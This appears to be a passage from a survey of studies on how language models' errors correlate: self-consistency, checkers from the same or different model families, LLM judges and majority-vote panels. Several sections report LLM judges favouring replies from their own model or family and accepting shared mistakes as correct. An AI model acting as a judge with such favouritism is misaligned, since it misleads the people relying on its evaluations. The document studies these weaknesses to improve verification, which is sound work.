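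Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how reasoning affects the chance that two wrong answers from a model to the same question will match. The study used two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, which lets users switch long reasoning on or off without changing the weights, and drew eight answers per question on five tests. Switching reasoning on raised the chance of a match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. The increase was almost as large on questions that the model often got wrong in both modes, so it didn't arise merely because reasoning had corrected the errors on easier questions.

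Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Users of such a model will see fewer wrong answers, but repeated sampling is less likely to expose those that remain.

### Results from stronger models

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled reasoning models five times on each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0% and the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about one point. Ku calls the gains negligible and the models' errors deterministic, because a model that misses a question usually gives the same wrong answer all five times. But GPT-5's first samples contained about 28 errors, and the vote corrected 18 of them without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Most of GPT-5's errors on this test were therefore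 random, and Ku's description fits the remaining ten better. Shuffling the options did not significantly change any model's accuracy, so the position effect that Ding found may be weak or absent in reasoning models.

Stable errors were more common in finance. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 questions from professional exams and financial reports. They asked each question in its original form and in sets of three variants, which reordered the options, paraphrased the question or translated it. This is a harder test of consistency than plain resampling because the prompt changes as well as the random draw. Of 2,014 wrong results, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In 77.7% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

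About 90% of all results were that consistent, so if consistency were unrelated to correctness, about 90% of the errors would have been that consistent too, rather than 60%. The paper's counts give an error rate of 5.8% for consistent results and 34% for inconsistent ones. Keeping only the consistent results would cut the overall error rate by a third, from 8.7%. However, the study counted 23,170 results from those 800 questions, so the totals may include the same misconception many times.

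In some tasks, agreement among a model's answers can be almost no evidence that they are correct. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models used a statistical threshold to select genes from experimental data. Repeated runs on the same input typically gave identical output, but some selections shared no genes with those of DESeq2, a standard program for such data. Sometimes a model consistently returned no genes at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), small models answered medical questions under five styles of prompt. Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate, and on 77 of 200 questions from one exam set it chose the same wrong option all five times.

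### Using disagreement to direct further checks

Users who can check only some of a model's results can use disagreement among samples to choose which ones. In the finance study, about one result in ten had a low consistency score, and those results contained 40% of the errors. Checking that tenth against a reliable source would find about four times as many errors as checking a random tenth.

The other 60% of the errors would remain among results that look dependable. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend checking a small sample with known answers before relying on agreement in a new field, then reporting the error rate among the results that pass the filter. That rate was about 6% for their finance questions and 48% for GPT-4.1 in Ding's GPQA results, so a threshold of 80% agreement doesn't imply any particular error rate.

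Agreement among samples can also save computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus forms. The rule needed 20 samples on average instead of 50 and made no more errors. Bahuguna tried a rule that stopped after eight samples if at least three-quarters of them matched, and otherwise drew all 64. It came within 0.2 points of the full vote's accuracy with 63% of the samples for one model and 71% for the other. Neither rule made the answers more accurate.

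The choice of model for the doubtful questions also matters. Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement GPQA questions from cheaper models up to GPT-4.1. At best, its majority answers were right 36% of the time, while using mini for everything would have scored 40%. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than mini on these questions, so paying more for it made the answers more consistent without adding information about which option was right.

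## Comparisons of checkers from the same and different model families

A user whose model keeps giving the same answer can ask another model. Many developers assume that a model from another company makes different mistakes. Several studies have tested this since 2025, and their results differ on how much switching model families helps.

### Matching wrong answers on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covers 349 open models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM covers 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so Kim and colleagues took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two wrong answers matched.

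| Leaderboard | Matches if wrong answers were random | Average matches | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 12.7% | 42.3% | 100% |
| HELM | 33.3% | 60% | 97.5% |

Part of the excess over the random rate may come from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. This makes little difference to a user, since two models that choose the same wrong option still don't corroborate each other.

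Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more matches. On HELM, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to the match rate, while having two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 14. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added nearly 7 points and a shared base architecture nearly 8, more than the 5 added by above-average accuracy in both models. These and a few other features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so a user who knew all of them still couldn't predict very well how often two particular models would match.

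Models from different developers can also make nearly all the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, differing on about four in 3,100. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Two of Meta's Llama models that do share a base matched less often, at 97%. A user who checked text-unicorn with palmyra would have caught almost none of its mistakes.

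More accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, but this doesn't by itself make them a bad pair, because they are both wrong less often. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates two quantities. Joint failure is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. Error agreement, shown in the table above, is the probability that their wrong answers match, given that both are wrong. Among questions that at least one model gets wrong, the product of the two is the share on which both models give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

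Using regressions, Kim and colleagues estimated that an average pair of models from different developers gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong, on both the Hugging Face and HELM leaderboards. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore have exposed a problem on about three-quarters of those questions. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average made fewer errors, but the share with the same wrong answer rose to about 26% on Hugging Face and 32% on HELM.

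Faulty answer keys may explain some of this rise. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the true answer, a study counts their answers as a shared error, and such cases make up more of the recorded errors as models improve. Ding found confident wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared, but these included answers to a question where the key listed B and every model chose D.

Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge, treating its answers as correct. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they marked shared mistakes as right. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had missed themselves.

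Models from different developers can also share errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster.

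### Checking solutions that another model wrote

The models on the leaderboards answered separately, but a checker usually sees the answer it has to judge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested checkers that see the answer in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks. Each model solved the problems and checked both its own solutions and other models'. The checker read the problem and the proposed answer, reasoned step by step, and judged whether the answer was correct.

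To measure how useful a checker was, Lu and colleagues defined

verifier gain = P(answer is right | checker accepts it) − P(answer is right)

A checker's gain is the number of percentage points by which its yes raises a user's confidence in a claim. In the earlier example of a model that is right 80% of the time, the checker that accepted 20% of false claims had a gain of 15 points, and the one that accepted 95% of them had a gain of zero. Accuracy can hide this difference, because a checker that approves everything this model writes is right 80% of the time but has a gain of zero.

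The gain also predicts how much accuracy improves when a program keeps requesting new solutions until the checker accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of right answers would approach the first term in the gain's definition. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher calculated gain improved more, and the calculated gain matched the actual improvement more closely with ten attempts than with three.

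Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of models in other families. The gap was wider for models that were better at solving problems, which accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers but slightly fewer of those from other families.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were in wording and content. Checkers accepted more of the other model's wrong answers when the solutions were more similar. This was true both within and across families, so a model from a different family may still be a poor choice of checker if it solves problems similarly.

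The two strongest groups of models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. They may already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a rough method, but the result fits the suggestion by Stav and colleagues that strong models leave fewer errors for a second check to correct.

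The advantage of using a checker from a different model family is harder to interpret than it appears from the ranking, because the gain depends on how good the solver is. For example, a checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would produce different gains with solvers of different accuracy.

| Solver's accuracy | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
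| 40% | 76% | 36 points |
| 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points |

The checker is equally reliable in every row. A strong model checking itself is always in a row near the bottom. When it checks other families, the average includes weaker solvers, whose mistakes may also be easier to spot. Some of the cross-family gain in the study could come from these weaker solvers rather than from differences between the models' errors.

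The definition of a family, however, may have understated the benefit of using a checker from a different family, because it counted related models as separate families. The main comparison used 21 models in four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are two generations from Alibaba, and the DeepSeek models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its own R1 model. So 17 of the 21 models were Qwen models or derived from them, and more than half of the cross-family pairs matched related models.

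Gains were also higher for tasks where checking is easier than solving (mathematics, Sudoku and logical formulas) than for common-sense and science questions. A model from another family can help with a science question only if it has learned the fact that the first model got wrong.

### Judges that favour their own family

Developers also use models to choose the better of two replies to open-ended requests, which have no answer key. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges favour replies from their own family. It used a large and a small model from each of four open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 requests, every judge family compared replies from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own replies.

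As with self-preference, a judge may favour replies from its own model family because they are better. Comparing how each judge treated its own family and the others mostly measured the quality of the replies. It made Qwen, which wrote the best replies, look heavily biased, by 16 points, and Yi, which wrote the worst, look unbiased. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the writer fixed and compared the judges.

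| Family that wrote the reply | Support from the judge of the same family | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Each model family got more support from its own judge than from the other families' judges. Two people who did not know which models wrote the replies agreed on a verdict for 248 of the comparisons. Controlling for these verdicts did not reduce the effect, although the two people agreed on only about two-thirds of the items they judged.

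The most likely cause is familiarity, which Wataoka and colleagues proposed as the cause of self-preference. A judge assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from its own family as to text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this in their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes that share of the effect, since the same quality in a reply may both make it predictable to the judge and raise its score.

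The order of the replies affected the verdict more than model family did. Swapping the two replies changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for Gemma. A user choosing between judges should ask for a verdict in each order before considering model family.

Other evidence on family preference is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their own families after adjusting for quality. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage when GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations by several models. On one measure, each gave its own family a slightly higher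 score than the other judge did, but the ranking stayed the same. The preference seems common but small. These figures reflect which replies judges like better, so they can't show how many false claims a checker from the same family would accept.

*Chain-of-Models* (2026) gave judges misleading cues, such as a hint that most people had chosen a particular option, and then had a second model audit their verdicts. An auditor from the judge's own family recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Auditors from other families could do better, but which one did best depended on the kind of cue. Tested alone, Kimi-K2.5 best resisted false majorities, appeals to authority and distracting details, while GLM-5 best resisted pressure to agree with the user.

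### Two models judging the same fixed claims

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, ranging in size from 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. The models judged claims taken from five existing collections, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", so neither model in a pair had written the text.

The comparison of families used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. There were two kinds, both trained on labelled examples. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activity for true claims and for false ones, and a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups.

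With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of checkers from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. False agreement, the share of false claims that both checkers accepted, was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9% versus 9.8%). With logistic probes, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families (0.35 versus 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

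Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs. They were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse, so Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. The formula for false agreement splits each result into the overlap expected by chance and the part added by correlation.

| Probe and pairing | Error correlation | Overlap expected by chance | Added by correlation | False agreement |
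|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean, different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Pairing models from different families can reduce only the part of false agreement that correlation adds, about half of the total, and it reduced that part by about one point at most. Dividing false agreement by the average error rate suggests that, with mass-mean probes, the second model accepted roughly 46% of the false claims the first had accepted when both models came from the same family, and 43% when they came from different families. Among pairs of similarly sized models, even the drop in correlation was no longer statistically reliable, though there were far fewer pairs to compare.

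False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, a far larger difference than the one between the two groups. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors was a poor way to find a pair with low false agreement. On short factual statements, that pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the rates were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs tended to include weaker models, whose additional errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

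Lu and colleagues found a clear benefit from using a checker from a different model family, while Gorbett and colleagues found almost none. Both can be right because the studies used false claims from different sources. In the first study, the false claims were the solver's own mistakes. A checker from the solver's family is more likely to share the misconception behind such a mistake, and the wording may also resemble its own. In the second study, the false claims came from a collection, so family could matter only if models from the same family had similar gaps in their knowledge. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

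The studies also measured different outcomes. Verifier gain rises when a checker accepts more right answers or when the solver is weaker, and neither affects false agreement. A probe can detect information that a model leaves out of its written answer, so the small benefit of using a different model family might be larger or smaller for the verdicts that users read. The experiment by Lu and colleagues is the closer match for someone checking a model's own answer, even though its families were less distinct than one would expect from their names.

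### Reviews by the same model and by outsiders

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested conditions even closer to ordinary use. He reused the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 from his earlier study, with their 150 planted errors, and added three reviewers from other developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. He ran ten review arrangements three times each on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions.

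Claude had made the mistakes under review, and no single reviewer from another model family differed significantly from Claude working in a new session. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score, at 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, scored below Claude, with 24.0% when it saw the original request and 27.0% when it saw only the finished work.

Combining two reviews gave the clearer result. One session with GPT-5.4 failed, so Song made the second comparison on 29 pieces of work.

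| Pieces of work | Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| 30 | Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| 29 | GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| 29 | Claude and GPT-5.4 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

When a review by GPT-5.4 replaced one of Claude's two reviews, the share of errors found rose 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22). But the mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4.1 points, and the interval (−2.1 to 10.3) includes zero. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two by Claude. Much of the mixed pair's benefit may therefore come from using a better reviewer.

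Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Both found 35, Claude alone found 21, GPT-5.4 alone found 29, and both missed the other 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54, so GPT-5.4 tended to miss some of the same errors as Claude despite coming from a different model family. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found by at least one model only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

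The results also seemed to depend on the kind of work. Claude scored higher than every model from another family on its own code, but they all scored higher than Claude on documentation. Song did not test these differences for significance. About 7% of the other models' false alarms flagged features or tools in Claude's work as non-existent, possibly because those features or tools were missing from their training data.

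Several problems with the data make the 14 points less reliable. Song excluded 44 of the 900 sessions. He could not confirm that 30 of them were unedited model output, and in the other 14 an outside reviewer crashed, timed out or returned something unreadable. The 30 were reviews in Claude's original session, so the comparison of pairs does not depend on them. But the remaining records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions without the raw output, so nobody can check their accuracy.

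Luck in the choice of runs is a smaller concern. Claude's three runs varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across different combinations of runs, two reviews by Claude found between 30.0% and 42.7% of the errors, and mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7%. The published figures are the highest in both ranges, but the gap between the lowest figures is about the same.

However, the scoring may have favoured the mixed pair. The scoring program credited findings partly by comparing their wording with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the program could have missed some of the errors Claude found. Song also tried the comparison on an older public set of 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. Replacing the second same-model review with one by Claude 3 Opus increased the errors found by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no gain.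 Song counts this result as neither support nor contradiction because the older set differs from his own in so many ways.

Because Claude wrote everything, the experiment can't show whether a reviewer helps by being different from the writer or by being better. Song suggests varying the writer and the reviewer independently, as Jin and colleagues did with their grid of medical models. If GPT-5.4 wrote the next 30 pieces and replacing one of its two reviews with Claude's still exposed more errors, then Claude, the weaker reviewer, would have helped by being different.

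## Tests of panels and majority votes

Developers who need to grade thousands of answers often have a panel of models vote. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for this in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They compared a panel of three small models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual judge. Each judge received a question, a model's answer and a human-written reference answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct.

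The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human graders. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average panel member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

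The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions, at about one-seventh of the cost. But on the first two sets every member also beat GPT-4 on its own, so most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4 rather than from voting. The panel scored 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member on those sets and 0.006 lower on the third. GPT-4's score also depended on the wording of the request, rising to 0.725 on Natural Questions when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink.

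Voting helped more with favouritism. In one test, each model that also served as a judge inflated its own score more than any other judge did, and a panel dilutes that effect. The panel's ranking of models was also closer to the public's, with a correlation of 0.917 against 0.883 for its best members. The panel produced that ranking by averaging scores from 1 to 5. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, shows that a single faulty judge can bias an average without limit when scores are unbounded. With three judges and a five-point scale, the bias can't exceed about 1.3 points, but that could still reverse a close ranking.

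The question-answering judges were given a reference answer, so many of their errors were probably slips in comparing two texts, which a vote can average out. People who ask several models whether a claim is true usually have no reference answer to give them.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, without giving them reference answers. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three sets. In two sets, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it chooses the likelier of two explanations. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

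On the main set, MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which by Kish's formula makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one unanimous failure. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. On the other two sets, the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other.

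The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of those. They were unanimous on 40% of the items that the majority got right and 10% of those it got wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Nine matching votes were therefore slightly weaker evidence than one yes from a checker that accepts 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones.

Kohli simulated nine independent judges to find out how well they would have done. The simulation divides the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed. Within each group, it records how often each real judge gave each possible label, depending on which label was correct. For example, a judge might have called a fifth of the true implications in the middle group "neutral". Each simulated judge then draws a label at random with those frequencies, independently of the others. Over 10,000 simulated votes per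 item, the majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 points more often than the real panel. The real panel fell short by 14 points on the second set and 7.6 on the third.

The simulated judges make as many mistakes as the real ones, so the 22 points measure what the panel lost because its judges made mistakes on the same items. Kohli attributes less than 7% of that loss to some items being harder than others. But the simulation measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item that is easy for people can be hard for most models. Such differences in difficulty are enough to make separately built checkers fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. When Kohli used ten groups instead of three, the share explained by difficulty doubled to 13.5%. The simulation therefore gives a good estimate of how much the panel loses to shared errors, but it can't separate the effect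 of similar training from that of items that would be hard for any model.

Kohli also tried giving some judges more weight than others. Weighting them by accuracy raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the weights were nearly equal and seldom changed the outcome. A second method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's reliability solely from the pattern of agreement among the judges. It lowered the score to 70.7%, probably because a judge that shares a popular mistake looks reliable. Across all the tests, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. A third method gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped with others'. It raised the score by 0.4 points on MNLI but lowered it by 2.5 on the set with two explanations.

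Kohli overstates the problem in claiming that no weighting could do much better because the panel contains only about two votes' worth of information. Giving all the weight to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the nine judges, would have scored 84.2% on the second set, closing almost half of the gap. However, a user needs items with known answers to find out which judge should get the weight.

Changing the wording of the request, the order of the labels or the randomness of sampling hardly affected the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Adding more judges did not help either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), Li, Yu and Li ran 32 models on the same three collections and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

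### When the standard is a human majority

These results count a judge as wrong whenever it departs from the most common human label, which was often a close call. At least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got "wrong", 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the label counted as correct, and on average 35% had chosen the panel's label. In some of these cases the models sided with a large minority of people and made no mistake in the ordinary sense.

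Ambiguous labels raise the number of errors, but they don't account for how often the judges err together, because the correlation persists when the right answer is clearer. On the 179 items with strong human agreement, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also ran the nine judges on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two replies and the correct choice is fixed in advance. There the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes and scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%.

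Human labels show how much correlation is unavoidable. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each MNLI item and found that they were worth 5.8 effective votes, a far smaller loss than that of the nine models. Because the draws were independent, the whole loss from ten to 5.8 came from people disagreeing more on some items than on others.

Li and colleagues compare a panel's votes with the full distribution of human labels rather than with a single correct label. If 60% of people pick one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a panel has no error when its votes split in the same proportions. They then calculate how many randomly drawn human labels would estimate those proportions as accurately as the 32 models do. The results for the three collections are 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4. Adding an unlimited number of judges similar to the existing ones would raise these only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A different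 measure, based on how varied the judges' deviations from the human labels are, gives values between 4.2 and 6.5 for the same panels. An "effective number" therefore means little unless its user specifies what the votes are supposed to estimate.

Models sometimes disagree with an answer key because the key is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. In six of those cases, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, but when nearly all models choose the same answer and the key disagrees, there is good reason to check the key.

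### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, turns the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, into a limit on accuracy. Call this rate β. A majority vote always outputs one of the members' answers. So does a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. On the co-failure questions every available answer is wrong, so

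accuracy ≤ 1 − β

and only a chooser that always finds a right answer when one exists will reach the limit. The most that any such method can gain over the best single model is the share of questions that model gets wrong, minus β. The limit does not apply to a system that writes a new answer after reading the members' answers, or one that runs a calculation of its own.

People who assemble panels usually look at the correlations between pairs of models. Chen proves that pairwise figures can't determine β when there are three or more models. Suppose three checkers each judge the same 100 claims as true or false. Each misjudges 20 claims, and any two of them share eight errors. Every pair then has an error correlation of 0.25, and Kish's formula gives exactly two effective votes. Two very different panels could both have these figures.

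| Claims, out of 100 | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three checkers right | 64 | 56 |
| One wrong | 12 | 36 |
| Two wrong | 24 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 8 |
| Majority right | 76 | 92 |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 64 of 64 | 56 of 64 |

Panel A has a co-failure rate of zero, yet its majority is right less often than any one of its members. Panel B has a co-failure rate of 8%, but its majority is right much more often. Panel B is therefore the better choice for someone who follows the majority, and Panel A for someone who acts only on unanimous verdicts. A tester has to count how often all three checkers are wrong about the same claim to tell the panels apart.

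Chen counted the problems that every model failed, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from MATH-500, a mathematics test without answer options. The best model scored 83.6%, so a method that always picked a correct answer when any model gave one could have gained 11.2 points.

For comparison, Chen estimated the co-failure rate from the pairwise correlations, using a standard statistical model in which the tendency to fail follows a bell curve. The estimate was 2.1% using the average correlation and 2.3% using the full set of pairwise correlations. With two models, the observed and estimated rates match by construction, but the gap between them widens as the group grows. A small set of problems that every model fails would produce this pattern, because adding models makes other joint failures rarer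 but doesn't affect these.

The co-failure rate is based on only 17 failures, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key or the grading program would also make every model appear to fail. If such mistakes caused five of the 17 failures, the rate would be 3.6%. Chen found a similar pattern on harder mathematics problems (13 failures in 298) and on programming tasks (5 in 63), which makes a fluke less likely, though these counts are also small.

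How often models all miss the same question depends heavily on the test's format. On each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. When Chen removed the options, 18 models all failed on 10 of 79 questions. A panel of language models graded those free answers, and the number of joint failures ranged from 3 to 19 depending on how many graders had to accept an answer. Guessing explains part of the contrast, because 52 models guessing at random among four options would all miss a question less than once in a million times.

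The same effect undermines a conclusion from a test of Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group knew the answers and the vote failed to recover them. But 15 random guessers would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of such questions, so the 98.4% figure is not evidence that the group knew the answers.

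In the study, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is better evidence of shared mistakes than the five questions that all 15 models missed. Of those five, two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, one depended on a document the models did not receive, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested doctrine.

A router may fall far short of a high ceiling. Chen tested four routers on a group of 15 models. The best scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model on the same questions. Another router, GPT-5-mini, read each question along with a description of every model's strengths and picked the same top model every time.

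### What to compare a vote with

The most encouraging results for plain voting come from models that answer questions about pictures. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 such models from eight families on three sets of questions. The table compares those results with those from the two panels of text models.

| Test | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference (MNLI), 9 models | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
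| Colombian law, 15 models | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| General questions about pictures (VQAv2), 17 models | 78.7% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Reading text in pictures (TextVQA), 17 models | 72.5% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| Multi-step questions about pictures (GQA), 17 models | 57.6% | 63.7% | 64.3% |

In every row the vote beats the average member, by 4 to 14 points. It clearly beats the best member only in reading text. By Bugaud's measure, the 17 models were equivalent to 3.6 independent voters on that set, 2.9 on the general questions and 2.5 on the multi-step ones. The vote's margin over the best model shrinks in the same order. Three sets are too few to establish a rule, but the direction matches what theory predicts.

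The relevant column depends on what the user knows. The average member is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise pick a model at random, and a vote is clearly better than that. On the law questions, it outscored 11 of the 15 models. If the user has enough answered questions to identify the best model, the vote has to beat that model to be worth its cost. Verga and colleagues used a third baseline, a popular large judge, which suited developers who were already paying for GPT-4. Kohli's simulated panel of nine models with independent errors shows how much accuracy real panels lose to shared errors, but no such panel is available to users.

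The best-member column also overstates what a user could expect from a single model, because the researchers identified the best member after seeing the scores. Voting gives some protection against choosing the wrong model. LLaVA-NeXT was the best of the 17 on multi-step questions, but a user who chose it for that reason and then gave it pictures containing text would have got 64.7% right, 21 points less than the vote.

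However, on 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions about pictures, the best model was right and the others outvoted it. Five of the 17 models came from one family, Qwen2.5-VL, so Bugaud tried giving each family a single vote. This corrected the result on 18% to 26% of those questions. But it also gave weak families as much influence as strong ones, and overall accuracy was higher than with an accuracy-weighted vote on only one of the three sets. A milder correction, which reduced the weight of large families and raised that of accurate ones, gained 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three. The largest gain came from training a small program on questions with known answers to choose among the candidate answers. It scored 66.5% on the multi-step questions, about two points above the best model.

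Weak members are often the reason a vote loses to the best model. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, and on a hard test the majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. But when Chen used only six models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

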